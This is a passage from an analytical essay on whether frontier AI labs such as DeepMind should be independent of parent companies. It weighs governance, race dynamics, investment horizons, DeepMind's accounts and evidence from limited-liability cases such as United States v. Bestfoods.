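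Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers into a single project. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard the lab's plans, and then helped set up OpenAI as a rival. Hassabis felt double-crossed. Someone who shared his original hope would see an independent DeepMind as a step backwards, because Google would still have had Google Brain and good reason to build it up, so one Google lab would have become two competing labs.

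But the founding of OpenAI also supports the case for separation. Its founders wanted a rival to DeepMind partly because Google owned it, so keeping DeepMind inside Google helped to create OpenAI. Musk had also tried and failed to buy DeepMind, so he might have started a rival whoever owned it. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced, and blames Musk and Altman more than any pressure from China.

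Having fewer labs does not necessarily slow the remaining ones. When Google merged its two AI labs in 2023, it promised faster progress and safer systems. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the combined lab overtook OpenAI within two and a half years.

A parent that keeps its lab may lose the researchers anyway. In a single week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for the protein work, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that many colleagues were moving to labs that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when the labs did. Spinning off DeepMind would have created one new rival, but Google kept it and still lost senior staff to two existing rivals, and it is also helping to fund Dean's new company.

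## The case that structure is secondary, with a worked example

Google, which owns its AI lab, and OpenAI, which has no parent company, signed similar deals with the Pentagon. People who think structure is secondary expect labs to act alike in this way. In their view, a lab's conduct depends on how hard its rivals press it, how much capital it needs and what the law can force it to do. They think a change in the law or in the competition would do more for safety than moving a lab into or out of a parent company, though they don't claim that boards and charters are worthless.

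### Why good intentions drift

The theory behind this view predates the AI boom. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments even when most shareholders want to keep them. Suppose a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to outsiders. Shareholders who would give up more than 83 cents to prevent a dollar of damage to others would vote for the clean option. But a buyer who cares only about profit can offer them $120 for the company, run it the dirty way and keep $30. Each shareholder knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, and that anyone who holds out may get a lower price later, so they all sell. Nobody makes the opposite bid, because a public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for a dirty company and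 then earn only $100 from it.

Hart and Zingales doubted that this still described American companies. Court rulings and takeover defences had made such bids difficult, and they thought drift survived mainly because directors wrongly believed they had a duty to maximise shareholder value. The takeover explanation applies even less to the leading independent labs. Nobody can buy control of Anthropic against its founders' wishes, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

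Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, nevertheless applied the idea to AI after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his argument. Tallarita allows that someone might design a company that resists drift, but says "no corporate planner has come up with one." Independent directors are not enough, because independence gives them no positive reason to pursue the public's interest. He thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable, and that even good governance can only help until governments step in.

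If no hostile bidder can take over a company, its *amoral drift* must have another cause. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes it to how young labs pay for what they need. Short of cash, they pay researchers, and sometimes a cloud supplier, partly in shares. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders." An employee who receives only a salary would prefer a stable employer, but one with shares gains from risky growth and can still threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake when they threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Some investors considered valuing the company's shares at zero after the dismissal. In February 2024, an investor bought shares from the staff at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before.

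The chapter admits that it is speculating about their motives, and loyalty to Altman would also explain the threat. In-house staff often hold shares too, but one model's success affects the value of Alphabet much less than that of a start-up. Equity therefore probably influences staff more in independent labs, which counts against the view that structure hardly matters. This influence is also hard to remove. A lab could pay its staff in shares that shrink after an accident, but such schemes usually run for three years and the danger may appear much later. It could instead borrow from lenders who accept a lower return if the lab keeps to its mission, but the chapter doubts that there are enough of them.

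### Rivals and the law

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether AI companies take too little care because they could not pay for a disaster. Trout found that large parents such as Alphabet could easily meet a $20 billion claim, while many start-ups might go bankrupt. Trout had previously treated this inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but came to think that the race for market share was at least as important. Trout guesses that Altman and Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

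A guess about two executives is weak evidence, and Trout recommends compulsory insurance while working for an AI insurance company. The paper's distinction between kinds of accident is more useful. Competition gives a lab good reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as invented answers, but little reason to spend money preventing a rare disaster. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, goes further and expects firms to release models that they privately believe will probably do great harm.

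Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, turns the race into a mathematical model. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during the period in which it advances from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. Danger builds up month by month into a total that Gan calls cumulative hazard. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers that total by about 0.083:

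- 0.0025 is the ordinary cost of waiting for income;
- 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds;
- 0.075 comes from the prize.

A rule that bound all three labs would accept the month for 0.0025, because if everyone slows down together nobody loses ground.

One lab can achieve little alone in this model. If it slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut their research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, the chance would fall to 6%. These numbers are illustrative. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the prize that would make them do so, so the model cannot show that the prize drives real labs.

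Gan's equations include the number of labs but not who owns them. The calculated chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In this model, a spin-off that created another serious competitor would therefore raise the risk, regardless of its charter.

Competition doesn't always worsen conduct, either. Hart and Zingales point out that when rivals have driven prices very low, a company gives up little profit by behaving well, so its shareholders may be more willing to vote for good conduct. But AI labs are competing for a very large prize, and behaving well could cost them a lot.

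On this view, the remedy is a rule that binds every lab. The closest so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. In-house and independent labs made the same promises. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not address speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Its audits could make the labs more careful, however.

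*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares voluntary commitments with legally binding regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that uses AI or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong and the leading labs' voluntary commitments as "failing" on the same scale. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty. Rost also argues that once one lab relaxes its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that medical devices are much easier to assess than the most capable AI systems.

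Antitrust law may even discourage restraint, because labs that agreed to pause development could face a case for restricting output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of such a case may deter useful cooperation even if the labs would win it, and proposes legal protection for joint safety work. Changing one lab's ownership would not remove that obstacle.

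### Who may say no

Defenders of structure reply that rivals and regulators can only put pressure on a company, while its structure determines who inside it decides what to do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) notes that by law the board, not the chief executive, is responsible for a company's conduct. A parent can replace its subsidiary's board, but no investor can replace OpenAI's Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Foundation can block any action by the company that relates to safety and security.

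Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. An ordinary subsidiary's directors could not have defied their parent in this way.

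But they did not get what they wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. OpenAI's board also had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Fried and Reiter conclude that directors of this kind can do too much as well as too little, and may damage the mission they are there to protect. Both cases support part of each argument. Structure had some effect, since the right to refuse changed what happened, but people who controlled money, labour or contracts could undo the refusal.

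### A release decision in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how ownership, liability and competition can interact. A lab has finished a model and can release it now or wait until it has fixed a safety problem. Releasing now earns the lab $2 billion more than waiting would. If the lab has a parent, the parent's other products gain a further $3 billion. Early release carries a 5% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm to outsiders and cost a parent another $40 billion through damage to its brand. A separate lab has total assets of $20 billion, so it cannot lose more than that however much harm it does.

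A parent that is liable for all the harm would gain 2 + 3 = 5 from releasing but expect to lose 0.05 × (100 + 40) = 7, so it waits. The separate lab would gain 2 and expect to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it releases. With these figures, keeping the unit inside the parent is safer, but the result is easy to reverse.

| Change to the example | Who decides | Gain from release | Expected loss | Decision |
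|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fully liable parent | 5 | 7 | Wait |
| None | Separate lab | 2 | 1 | Release |
| Parent's other products gain 8, not 3 | Fully liable parent | 10 | 7 | Release |
| Separate lab has assets of 100, not 20 | Separate lab | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| Limited liability shields the parent | Shielded parent | 5 | 3 | Release |
| Waiting hands 4 to a rival | Fully liable parent | 9 | 7 | Release |
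| Waiting hands 4 to a rival | Separate lab with assets of 100 | 6 | 5 | Release |

The shielded parent can lose the 20 it has in its subsidiary and the 40 of brand value, but it does not pay for the rest of the harm. Its expected loss is therefore 0.05 × 60 = 3.

The owners also differ in how likely an accident must be before they choose to wait. With no rival, the fully liable parent waits if the chance is above about 3.6%, the shielded parent above 8.3%, and the separate lab with assets of 20 above 10%. The separate lab with assets of 100 is the most cautious and waits above 2%, because it has almost as much to lose as the liable parent and no other products that would benefit from an early release. Supporters of separation could fairly say that this is the kind of lab they have in mind.

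Pressure from a rival makes both cautious owners release, as people who think structure is secondary would expect, but the separate lab takes more pressure to move. The liable parent releases once waiting would give a rival more than 2, while the well-capitalised separate lab releases only when that figure passes 3.

In this arithmetic, the parent whose other products gain 8 could expect to profit from an early release even after compensating every victim and absorbing the damage to its brand. But if it had promised to fix known safety problems before release, it would have broken a safety commitment.

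### Where the views part

People who disagree about separation are often giving different answers to four questions.

- How far ahead do the decision-makers look? The example treats a loss years from now as equal to a gain today. If the liable parent's executives give only half weight to an accident that may happen after they have left, their expected loss falls from 7 to 3.5 and they release.
- How much of the harm would they pay for? The answer depends on the lab's assets, the parent's brand and whether a court can reach the parent, which is why studies of limited liability matter here.
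- Can anyone refuse, and make the refusal last? Suppose the separate lab has only 20 in assets, but its directors count all 100 of the harm to outsiders. They compare 2 with 5 and wait, provided that nobody can replace them.
- What does a rival gain from a delay? If the answer is a great deal, even careful owners may release, and only a rule that binds the rival too will reliably change their decision.

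The arithmetic leaves out conscience, which stops some people from releasing a product they believe is dangerous, whatever it would earn. Competition makes even their choice harder, because a less careful company may take the market and do more damage. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, and leave the question open. OpenAI's founders faced a version of this question when they decided that somebody other than Google should build AGI first.

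The example also leaves out error, since nobody would know that the chance of an accident was 5%. If hurried testers estimated it at 1%, the liable parent would expect to lose only 1.4 and would release the model by mistake. Better testing would correct that decision, but it would not change the decision of the separate lab with assets of 20, which releases the model at either figure.

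## Does separation lengthen the investment horizon?

An owner who cares little about events ten years away will underfund slow research and accept risks whose harm would come years later. Supporters of separation say a lab without a parent can plan further ahead, while opponents say only a rich parent can fund research that takes years to produce results. AI labs are too few and too new for a statistical study, but economists have long studied how investment changes when ordinary businesses separate from their parent companies, and their findings help interpret DeepMind's accounts.

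### Investment before and after a spin-off

Most of this research relies on Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If a company's buildings and machines would cost $100 million to replace and investors value the company at $150 million, its q is 1.5. This means investors expect the assets to earn more than they cost, so the company should buy more. When q is below 1, it should invest less. Economists therefore judge how well a company invests by how closely its spending follows q.

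Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (2002), in *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spinoffs*, applied this test to 160 businesses that left their parents between 1981 and 1996. They started with 324 spin-offs and dropped, among others, financial companies and cases where the parent had already sold part of the unit. Spin-offs suited them because no cash changes hands, so they could watch the same business under two systems of funding. A division has no share price, so they gave each one the median q of independent companies in its industry. They then estimated this equation over the three years before and the three years after each spin-off:

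investment = a + b₁ × q + b₂ × (q × before) + b₃ × before

Investment is capital spending divided by assets, and "before" equals 1 in the years under the parent and 0 afterwards. The full equation also allows for lasting differences between businesses and for good and bad years in the economy. The response of investment to q is b₁ after the spin-off and b₁ + b₂ before it, so a negative b₂ means the response was weaker under the parent.

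Under the parent, the link between a unit's investment and its industry's q was about half as strong as after the spin-off, though in this simple analysis chance could explain the difference. The difference became statistically significant when Gertner and colleagues allowed for the profits of the unit and its parent. The effect was modest. A typical rise in an industry's q raised a unit's investment from 8.2% of its assets to 8.4% under the parent, and to 8.8% after the spin-off.

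The whole gain came from the 90 units whose industries had little to do with the parent's other businesses. In this group, the same kind of rise had almost no effect on investment before the spin-off, but afterwards raised it from 8.7% of assets to 9.7%. Powers's explanation, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Spinoffs Lead to Better Financing Decisions*, is that headquarters seems to share money equally among its divisions, whatever their prospects. The other 70 units worked in industries related to the parent's, and their investment became no more responsive to q. An AI lab inside Google or Meta is much more like these 70, because its work feeds directly into the parent's products.

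Two other findings are more relevant to the investment horizon. Average investment did not change relative to other companies in the same industry, so separation redistributed spending without increasing it. A unit's investment also stopped following its parent's profits after the spin-off and began following its own. A business with no profits of its own would therefore lose the support of its parent's profits by leaving. But a parent's profits can fall too. Gertner and colleagues cite earlier research by Owen Lamont on the 1986 oil price crash, when diversified oil companies cut capital spending across their businesses, including those unrelated to oil.

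Ahn and Denis (2004), in *Internal capital markets and investment policy*, found similar gains in 106 spin-offs from the same period. Before separating, these companies had invested less in their most promising divisions than single-business rivals did. Ahn's doctoral thesis, *Efficiency of the internal capital markets and corporate spinoff decision*, found little evidence that weak divisions had overspent or been subsidized by other divisions. The main problem seems to have been underinvestment in good divisions, which is what supporters of an independent AI lab would worry about.

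### Two reasons to doubt the gain

Çolak and Whited (2007), in *Spin-offs, Divestitures, and Conglomerate Investment*, found no evidence of any improvement once they had made two corrections.

Parents do not choose at random which divisions to let go. Suppose a company spins off a division just after hiring a better chief executive. Its investment would probably have improved anyway, but comparing the company with its own past would attribute all of the improvement to the spin-off. To correct for this, Çolak and Whited used a control sample of other firms, and found that firms that separate differ from the control firms in important ways. Gertner and colleagues had themselves warned that the companies with the most wasteful internal funding have the most reason to break up.

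Çolak and Whited also corrected for errors in q, since share prices and accounting values reflect a company's opportunities only roughly. Suppose a business always raises its investment by 2% of assets when its true q rises by one point. If the errors in measured q vary as much as true q does, a researcher will estimate a response of only 1%. If measured q then becomes accurate after the spin-off, perhaps because the business now resembles the independent companies in the benchmark, the estimate will double even though the business's behavior hasn't changed.

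Gertner and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They repeated their test on 57 units that had separated from parents in unrelated businesses and worked in a single industry. The benchmark should have been about equally accurate for these units before and after separation, and the result was much the same. Measurement error is therefore a less likely explanation for their finding, but the choice of which units to separate could still explain it. It seems safest to treat the gain as unproven, and as small or absent for units whose work is close to their parent's.

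Feldman (2016), in *Corporate Spin-Offs and Capital Allocation Decisions*, found that a parent company's investment follows opportunity more closely after it spins off a unit, probably because its managers have fewer businesses to think about. The improvement was largest immediately after the spin-off and then faded.

*A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) models a two-division company for which raising outside money is expensive. When the company has plenty of cash, it puts more into the more productive division. When cash runs short, it favours the less risky one, and it may even sell a productive division to raise money. This is theory, but it suggests that a parent will keep funding risky research only while it has plenty of cash. Alphabet has a great deal of cash and is spending it quickly. According to the technology reporter Tom Quinn, it expected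 capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, when analysts had expected about $115 billion.

### A responsive owner need not be patient

These studies measure how closely a company's spending follows market valuations, but patient owners often have to ignore those valuations. When Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, few investors thought AI would make money, and an owner who followed q would have given them very little. The same owner would spend heavily on AI in 2026 and cut back as soon as valuations fell. A researcher with an eight-year project would do badly under such an owner, even if these studies counted the spending as efficient.

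Gertner and colleagues also had to leave out research and development, because few parent companies had published figures for it by division. They counted only capital spending, which for an AI lab would include computers but not researchers' salaries. Studies of patents address the question more directly.

*Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) compared companies that conglomerates had bought with companies whose sale to a conglomerate had fallen through for reasons unrelated to their research. The acquired companies went on to produce fewer and less original patents, mainly because the inventors who stayed became less productive. The drop was larger where headquarters moved money between divisions more actively. The conglomerates also did more of their research through alliances and joint ventures.

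Google has recently done something similar with Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Google would collaborate with the company on research. But Seru's result covers purchases outside the buyer's industry. DeepMind's best-known achievements, in Go and protein structure, also came after Google bought it.

A lab that leaves its parent may eventually sell shares to the public, as many independent companies do. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that listed on the stock market with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. A company might withdraw because its research is going badly, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index just after filing, which affect the decision to list but not the quality of the research. Listed companies kept producing about as many patents, but other inventors cited those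 patents roughly 40% less. Skilled inventors left, and the inventors who stayed did less original work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from others.

*Financial Dependence and Innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) gives a reason not to apply this result directly to AI. It found that in industries that depend heavily on outside capital, public companies produced more and better patents than similar private ones. Few companies depend on outside capital as much as AI labs do, so a listing might pay for research that a lab could not otherwise afford, even if it made some of that research less adventurous. Anthropic listed in November 2026, too recently for either effect to show.

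Private equity funds usually plan to sell a company within a few years. In *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment*, Lerner, Sørensen and Strömberg (2011) studied nearly 500 buyouts and found no sign that the new owners had cut back on innovation. The companies' later patents drew more citations and were more concentrated in their main fields. An owner who plans to sell soon can apparently still pay for research if a future buyer will value it. Most of these companies were established businesses with steady income, though, so the finding may not apply to an AI lab that loses billions a year.

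The best evidence for long horizons comes from companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark and include Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other Danish companies. Supporters of OpenAI's nonprofit control could fairly cite this, but some of the stability probably predates foundation ownership, because a founder is most likely to give a company to a foundation when it is already profitable and needs little from investors. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, controls a company that must keep raising money from investors.

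### How Alphabet has paid for DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014 and covered its losses for years. DeepMind lost £282 million before tax in 2017, more than double the previous year's loss, according to Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*. *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) gives £302 million for the same year, apparently after tax. The table uses the £302 million figure so that the years are comparable.

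| Year | Revenue | Result | Money between DeepMind and its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | £302m loss | |
| 2018 | £103m | £470m loss | DeepMind owes its owner £883m |
| 2019 | £266m | £477m loss | Google waives a £1.1bn loan |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £113m profit | DeepMind pays a £175m dividend |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £174m profit | No dividend |

DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019 add up to about £1.25 billion, three times its purchase price. Google had financed much of this with loans. According to Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), Google's Irish unit then waived both the repayment and the interest on a loan large enough to cover the losses. An outside lender would have been very unlikely to do that. A venture capital fund might have accepted similar losses, but it would have wanted more shares in return.

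DeepMind's later profits come from a margin it adds to the fees it charges other Alphabet companies for research, so they are not evidence that it found outside customers. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, those fees exceeded its administrative expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. In 2024 its revenue fell by £202 million, but its expenses fell by £277 million and its profit rose. Alphabet decides what it pays its own subsidiary, so DeepMind's profit is a poor measure of how much its research is worth.

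The same caution applies to the earlier losses. Most of DeepMind's revenue in 2017 already came from work for Google, such as cooling its data centres. If Google had paid more for that work, DeepMind would have reported a smaller loss at no cost to Alphabet as a whole. The accounts do show that Alphabet paid the lab's costs for years, whether or not the work brought in outside revenue.

Alphabet could easily afford this patience. DeepMind's loss in 2019 was around 2% of Alphabet's $34 billion profit that year. Its support was also informal. DeepMind's directors had a written assurance of financial support for at least a year, and the directors who signed the 2024 accounts relied on a twelve-month assurance from Google. Auditors often ask for a letter like this, and parent companies usually renew it, but DeepMind's ten-year research programme still depended on annual promises. The $15 billion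 that Google offered during the talks over DeepMind's independence would have covered more than twenty years of losses at the 2019 rate.

Alphabet also wants something different from the lab now. Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that DeepMind had become "the AI engine room of Google." *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer who said that when something at Google underperforms, the company usually responds with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities." Economists would call that an efficient internal capital market, though a researcher who lost computing time to the coding team would describe it less favourably. Google denies that DeepMind is losing its independence and says the lab will keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

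### What an independent lab has to raise

Before Google bought it, DeepMind relied on successive funding rounds. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese writer's notes on Hassabis's biography, lists $2.3 million from Peter Thiel for nearly half the company, $5 million from Elon Musk, and a $25 million round in 2013. By this account, Hassabis had grown tired of repeatedly proving DeepMind's value to investors. The three sums total about $32 million, enough to cover six or seven weeks of DeepMind's staff costs in 2017.

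Researchers have become far more expensive since 2017, when DeepMind spent £200 million on about 700 people, or roughly £290,000 each. In 2025, OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 people, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). At that rate, 700 people would cost £1.6 billion a year, before any spending on computing power. The comparison is rough, because a small foreign office may employ unusually senior people. Much of the cost is also in share awards, which require no cash when the company grants them. But these awards help keep staff only while the shares seem likely to rise, so the lab has to keep impressing investors even in years when it does not need their money.

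Investors will sometimes wait years for a return. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, may not sell a medicine for years, yet Koopman (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*, reports that it was in talks to raise new money in October. A successful medicine could repay investors many times over. They have much less reason to wait for research that can at best prevent an accident.

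Leaked documents suggested that OpenAI would need $660 billion by 2030, several hundred times what DeepMind lost between 2017 and 2019. Alphabet was willing to fund a lab that cost it a few hundred million pounds a year, but a parent might not be as patient with one that costs tens of billions. No independent lab has yet been through a long period in which investors lost interest in AI.

### Whether the money reaches safety research

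Long-term funding helps safety research only if the lab spends some of it on that research. A lab that spends £1 billion a year on research and gives 5% to safety spends £50 million on it. If a richer owner doubles the budget and the share falls to 2%, safety gets £40 million. Even if the share stays at 5%, the lab's ability to build powerful models may grow faster than its understanding of how to control them.

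Some safety research also improves the product, such as work that makes a model follow instructions or invent fewer answers, so an impatient owner will fund it as readily as a patient one. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers has no obvious buyer, so it depends more on the owner's patience.

Nobody outside the labs can say how much they spend on safety research. The studies of spin-offs did not measure research spending. The studies of patents cannot separate safety research from other research, and much safety work never leads to a patent. DeepMind's accounts do not break down its research by subject, but they report its academic donations and sponsorships, which are unlikely to earn Alphabet much. These fell from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024, although DeepMind's profit rose by more than half. The fall may reflect only the timing of grants, or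 another Alphabet company may have taken them over, and few of the grants may have been for safety work.

To find out whether separation helps, researchers would need to know how many people and how much computing time a lab gives to safety for several years before and after a change of owner. Google's 2023 merger of its two AI labs could have provided a similar comparison for integration, the opposite of separation. But DeepMind's accounts record only that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company."

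## Do separate subsidiaries take more risk?

An owner may also accept more risk if someone else will bear the harm. Limited liability lets a parent control a subsidiary's budget while risking only what the subsidiary owns. Economists have studied whether this leads parents to spend less on safety, mostly in industries such as chemicals, metals and oil, where regulators keep records of pollution and violations.

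### How a limited loss weakens care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the theory. Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it is too poor to pay what a court orders. In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, the best choice for everyone together is the one that minimises

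x + p(x) × L

A company that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets, y, are smaller than L, will instead minimise

x + p(x) × y

Each accident the company prevents now saves it less, so it spends less on care. The table shows this effect with invented figures, in millions of dollars, for an accident that would cause $200 million of harm. The last three columns show the cost of care plus the company's expected loss.

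| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Company that can pay 200 | Company with assets of 100 | Company with assets of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Basic | 4 | 5% | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Full | 8 | 2% | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |

The company that can pay in full chooses full care, the one with assets of 100 chooses basic care, and the one with assets of 40 chooses none.

These figures apply under strict liability, where a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing for an accident. The company with assets of 100 would then choose full care, because spending 8 on care is better than an expected cost of 9. The company with assets of 40 would still take no care.

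In Shavell's model, a company with few assets may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. For example, a utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance. If it has $30,000 and insures against a $100,000 claim, 70% of its premium covers losses it would not have had to pay without insurance.

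In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman apply this reasoning to a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary. A rich parent that runs the business in the table as a division takes full care, at an expected cost of 12. If it instead moves the business into a subsidiary with assets of 40 and tells the directors to take no care, its expected cost falls to 4. The parent saves 8, but victims now face an expected uncompensated loss of 16, because they have a 10% chance of losing the 160 that the subsidiary cannot pay.

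A parent can put even less of its own money at risk by having the subsidiary borrow against its assets, because those lenders collect before accident victims do. It can also close the subsidiary, because American states commonly let claimants pursue the owners of a dissolved company for only three to five years, and some hazards take longer to appear.

Some lawyers doubt that many companies behave this way. *Corporate Judgment Proofing*, a reply to the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, uses figures on secured debt, assets and insurance to argue that companies mostly choose not to shield their assets from legal claims. Evidence from Texas suggests that the problem is real among small companies. In 2001 the state required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. The economist Judson Boomhower compared small and large drillers before and after the change. According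 to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often afterwards, while large drillers' record did not change. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry.

### The Bestfoods ruling

The best evidence about parent companies comes from a lawsuit over a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary in 1965 to buy the plant, which was already polluting its surroundings and continued to do so. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt in 1977. State officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. A 1980 law known as Superfund lets the federal government recover cleanup costs from whoever owned or operated a site. The subsidiary no longer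 existed when the government sued in 1989, so the government pursued CPC.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. In some circuits, as the courts' regions are called, a parent counted if it had the power to control its subsidiary or had taken an active part in running it. Elsewhere, the parent had to pay only if a court would "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the subsidiary's separate existence because its owner has abused that separation, for example to commit fraud.

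In June 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Unless a court pierces the corporate veil, a parent pays only if it operated the polluting facility itself. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, a parent can choose its subsidiary's directors and put its own executives in senior posts there without becoming liable, because courts presume that these people act for the subsidiary when they do its work. A parent would be liable if its own staff managed the plant's waste, and the Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether one CPC official had done so.

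The ruling strengthened parents' protection in seven circuits and changed little in the others, where judges already used the narrow test. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing the change in emissions at subsidiaries' plants in the affected circuits with the change at plants elsewhere. If emissions fell by 3% in the affected circuits and 10% in the others, for example, they would attribute the gap of seven percentage points to the ruling.

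Their data came from the federal Toxic Release Inventory for 1994 to 2003 and covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that belonged to the same parent and adjusted for year-to-year changes in the use of each chemical, so a parent's general financial trouble or a new rule about one chemical would not distort the result.

In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected circuits released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than they otherwise would have. They also did 15–17% less production-related abatement, which means preventing pollution by changing the production process, such as by modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no similar drop in abatement through working practices such as record keeping. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra waste seems to have come from less prevention rather than more production.

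Other checks also suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Emissions in the two groups of circuits followed similar trends before 1998. Emissions did not increase at plants with no parent company, which a local economic boom should also have affected. Releases into air and water, which Superfund cleanups rarely cover, did not clearly rise either.

A parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. As the theory predicts, the increase in pollution and the fall in abatement both came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores. The effects were also larger where the parent was closer to financial distress. Akey and Appel urge caution about these comparisons because the plants in the smaller groups also differed in other ways.

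The ruling may also have left subsidiaries financially weaker. The share with high-risk credit scores rose by about a percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. This may be because parents left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's insolvency cost them less. Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the day the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% more than shares in other parents.

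Not everyone expected the ruling to have much effect. Hopkins (1999), in *United States v. Bestfoods*, pointed out that the Court had not defined exactly what counted as operating a plant, and that appeals courts were struggling to apply the decision. If companies were also unsure of their protection, the study may understate how they would respond to a clear rule. Still, the 5–9% rise was moderate, far from the collapse in care that the simplest version of the theory would predict, and other regulations on waste remained in force.

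### Deeper layers and smaller firms

Large groups often stack subsidiaries under other subsidiaries, so a claimant who wants the parent's money may have to get past several companies. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, studied the largest American chemical groups between 2010 and 2019. Each additional corporate layer between a plant and its parent was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is, or roughly 14% by mass alone.

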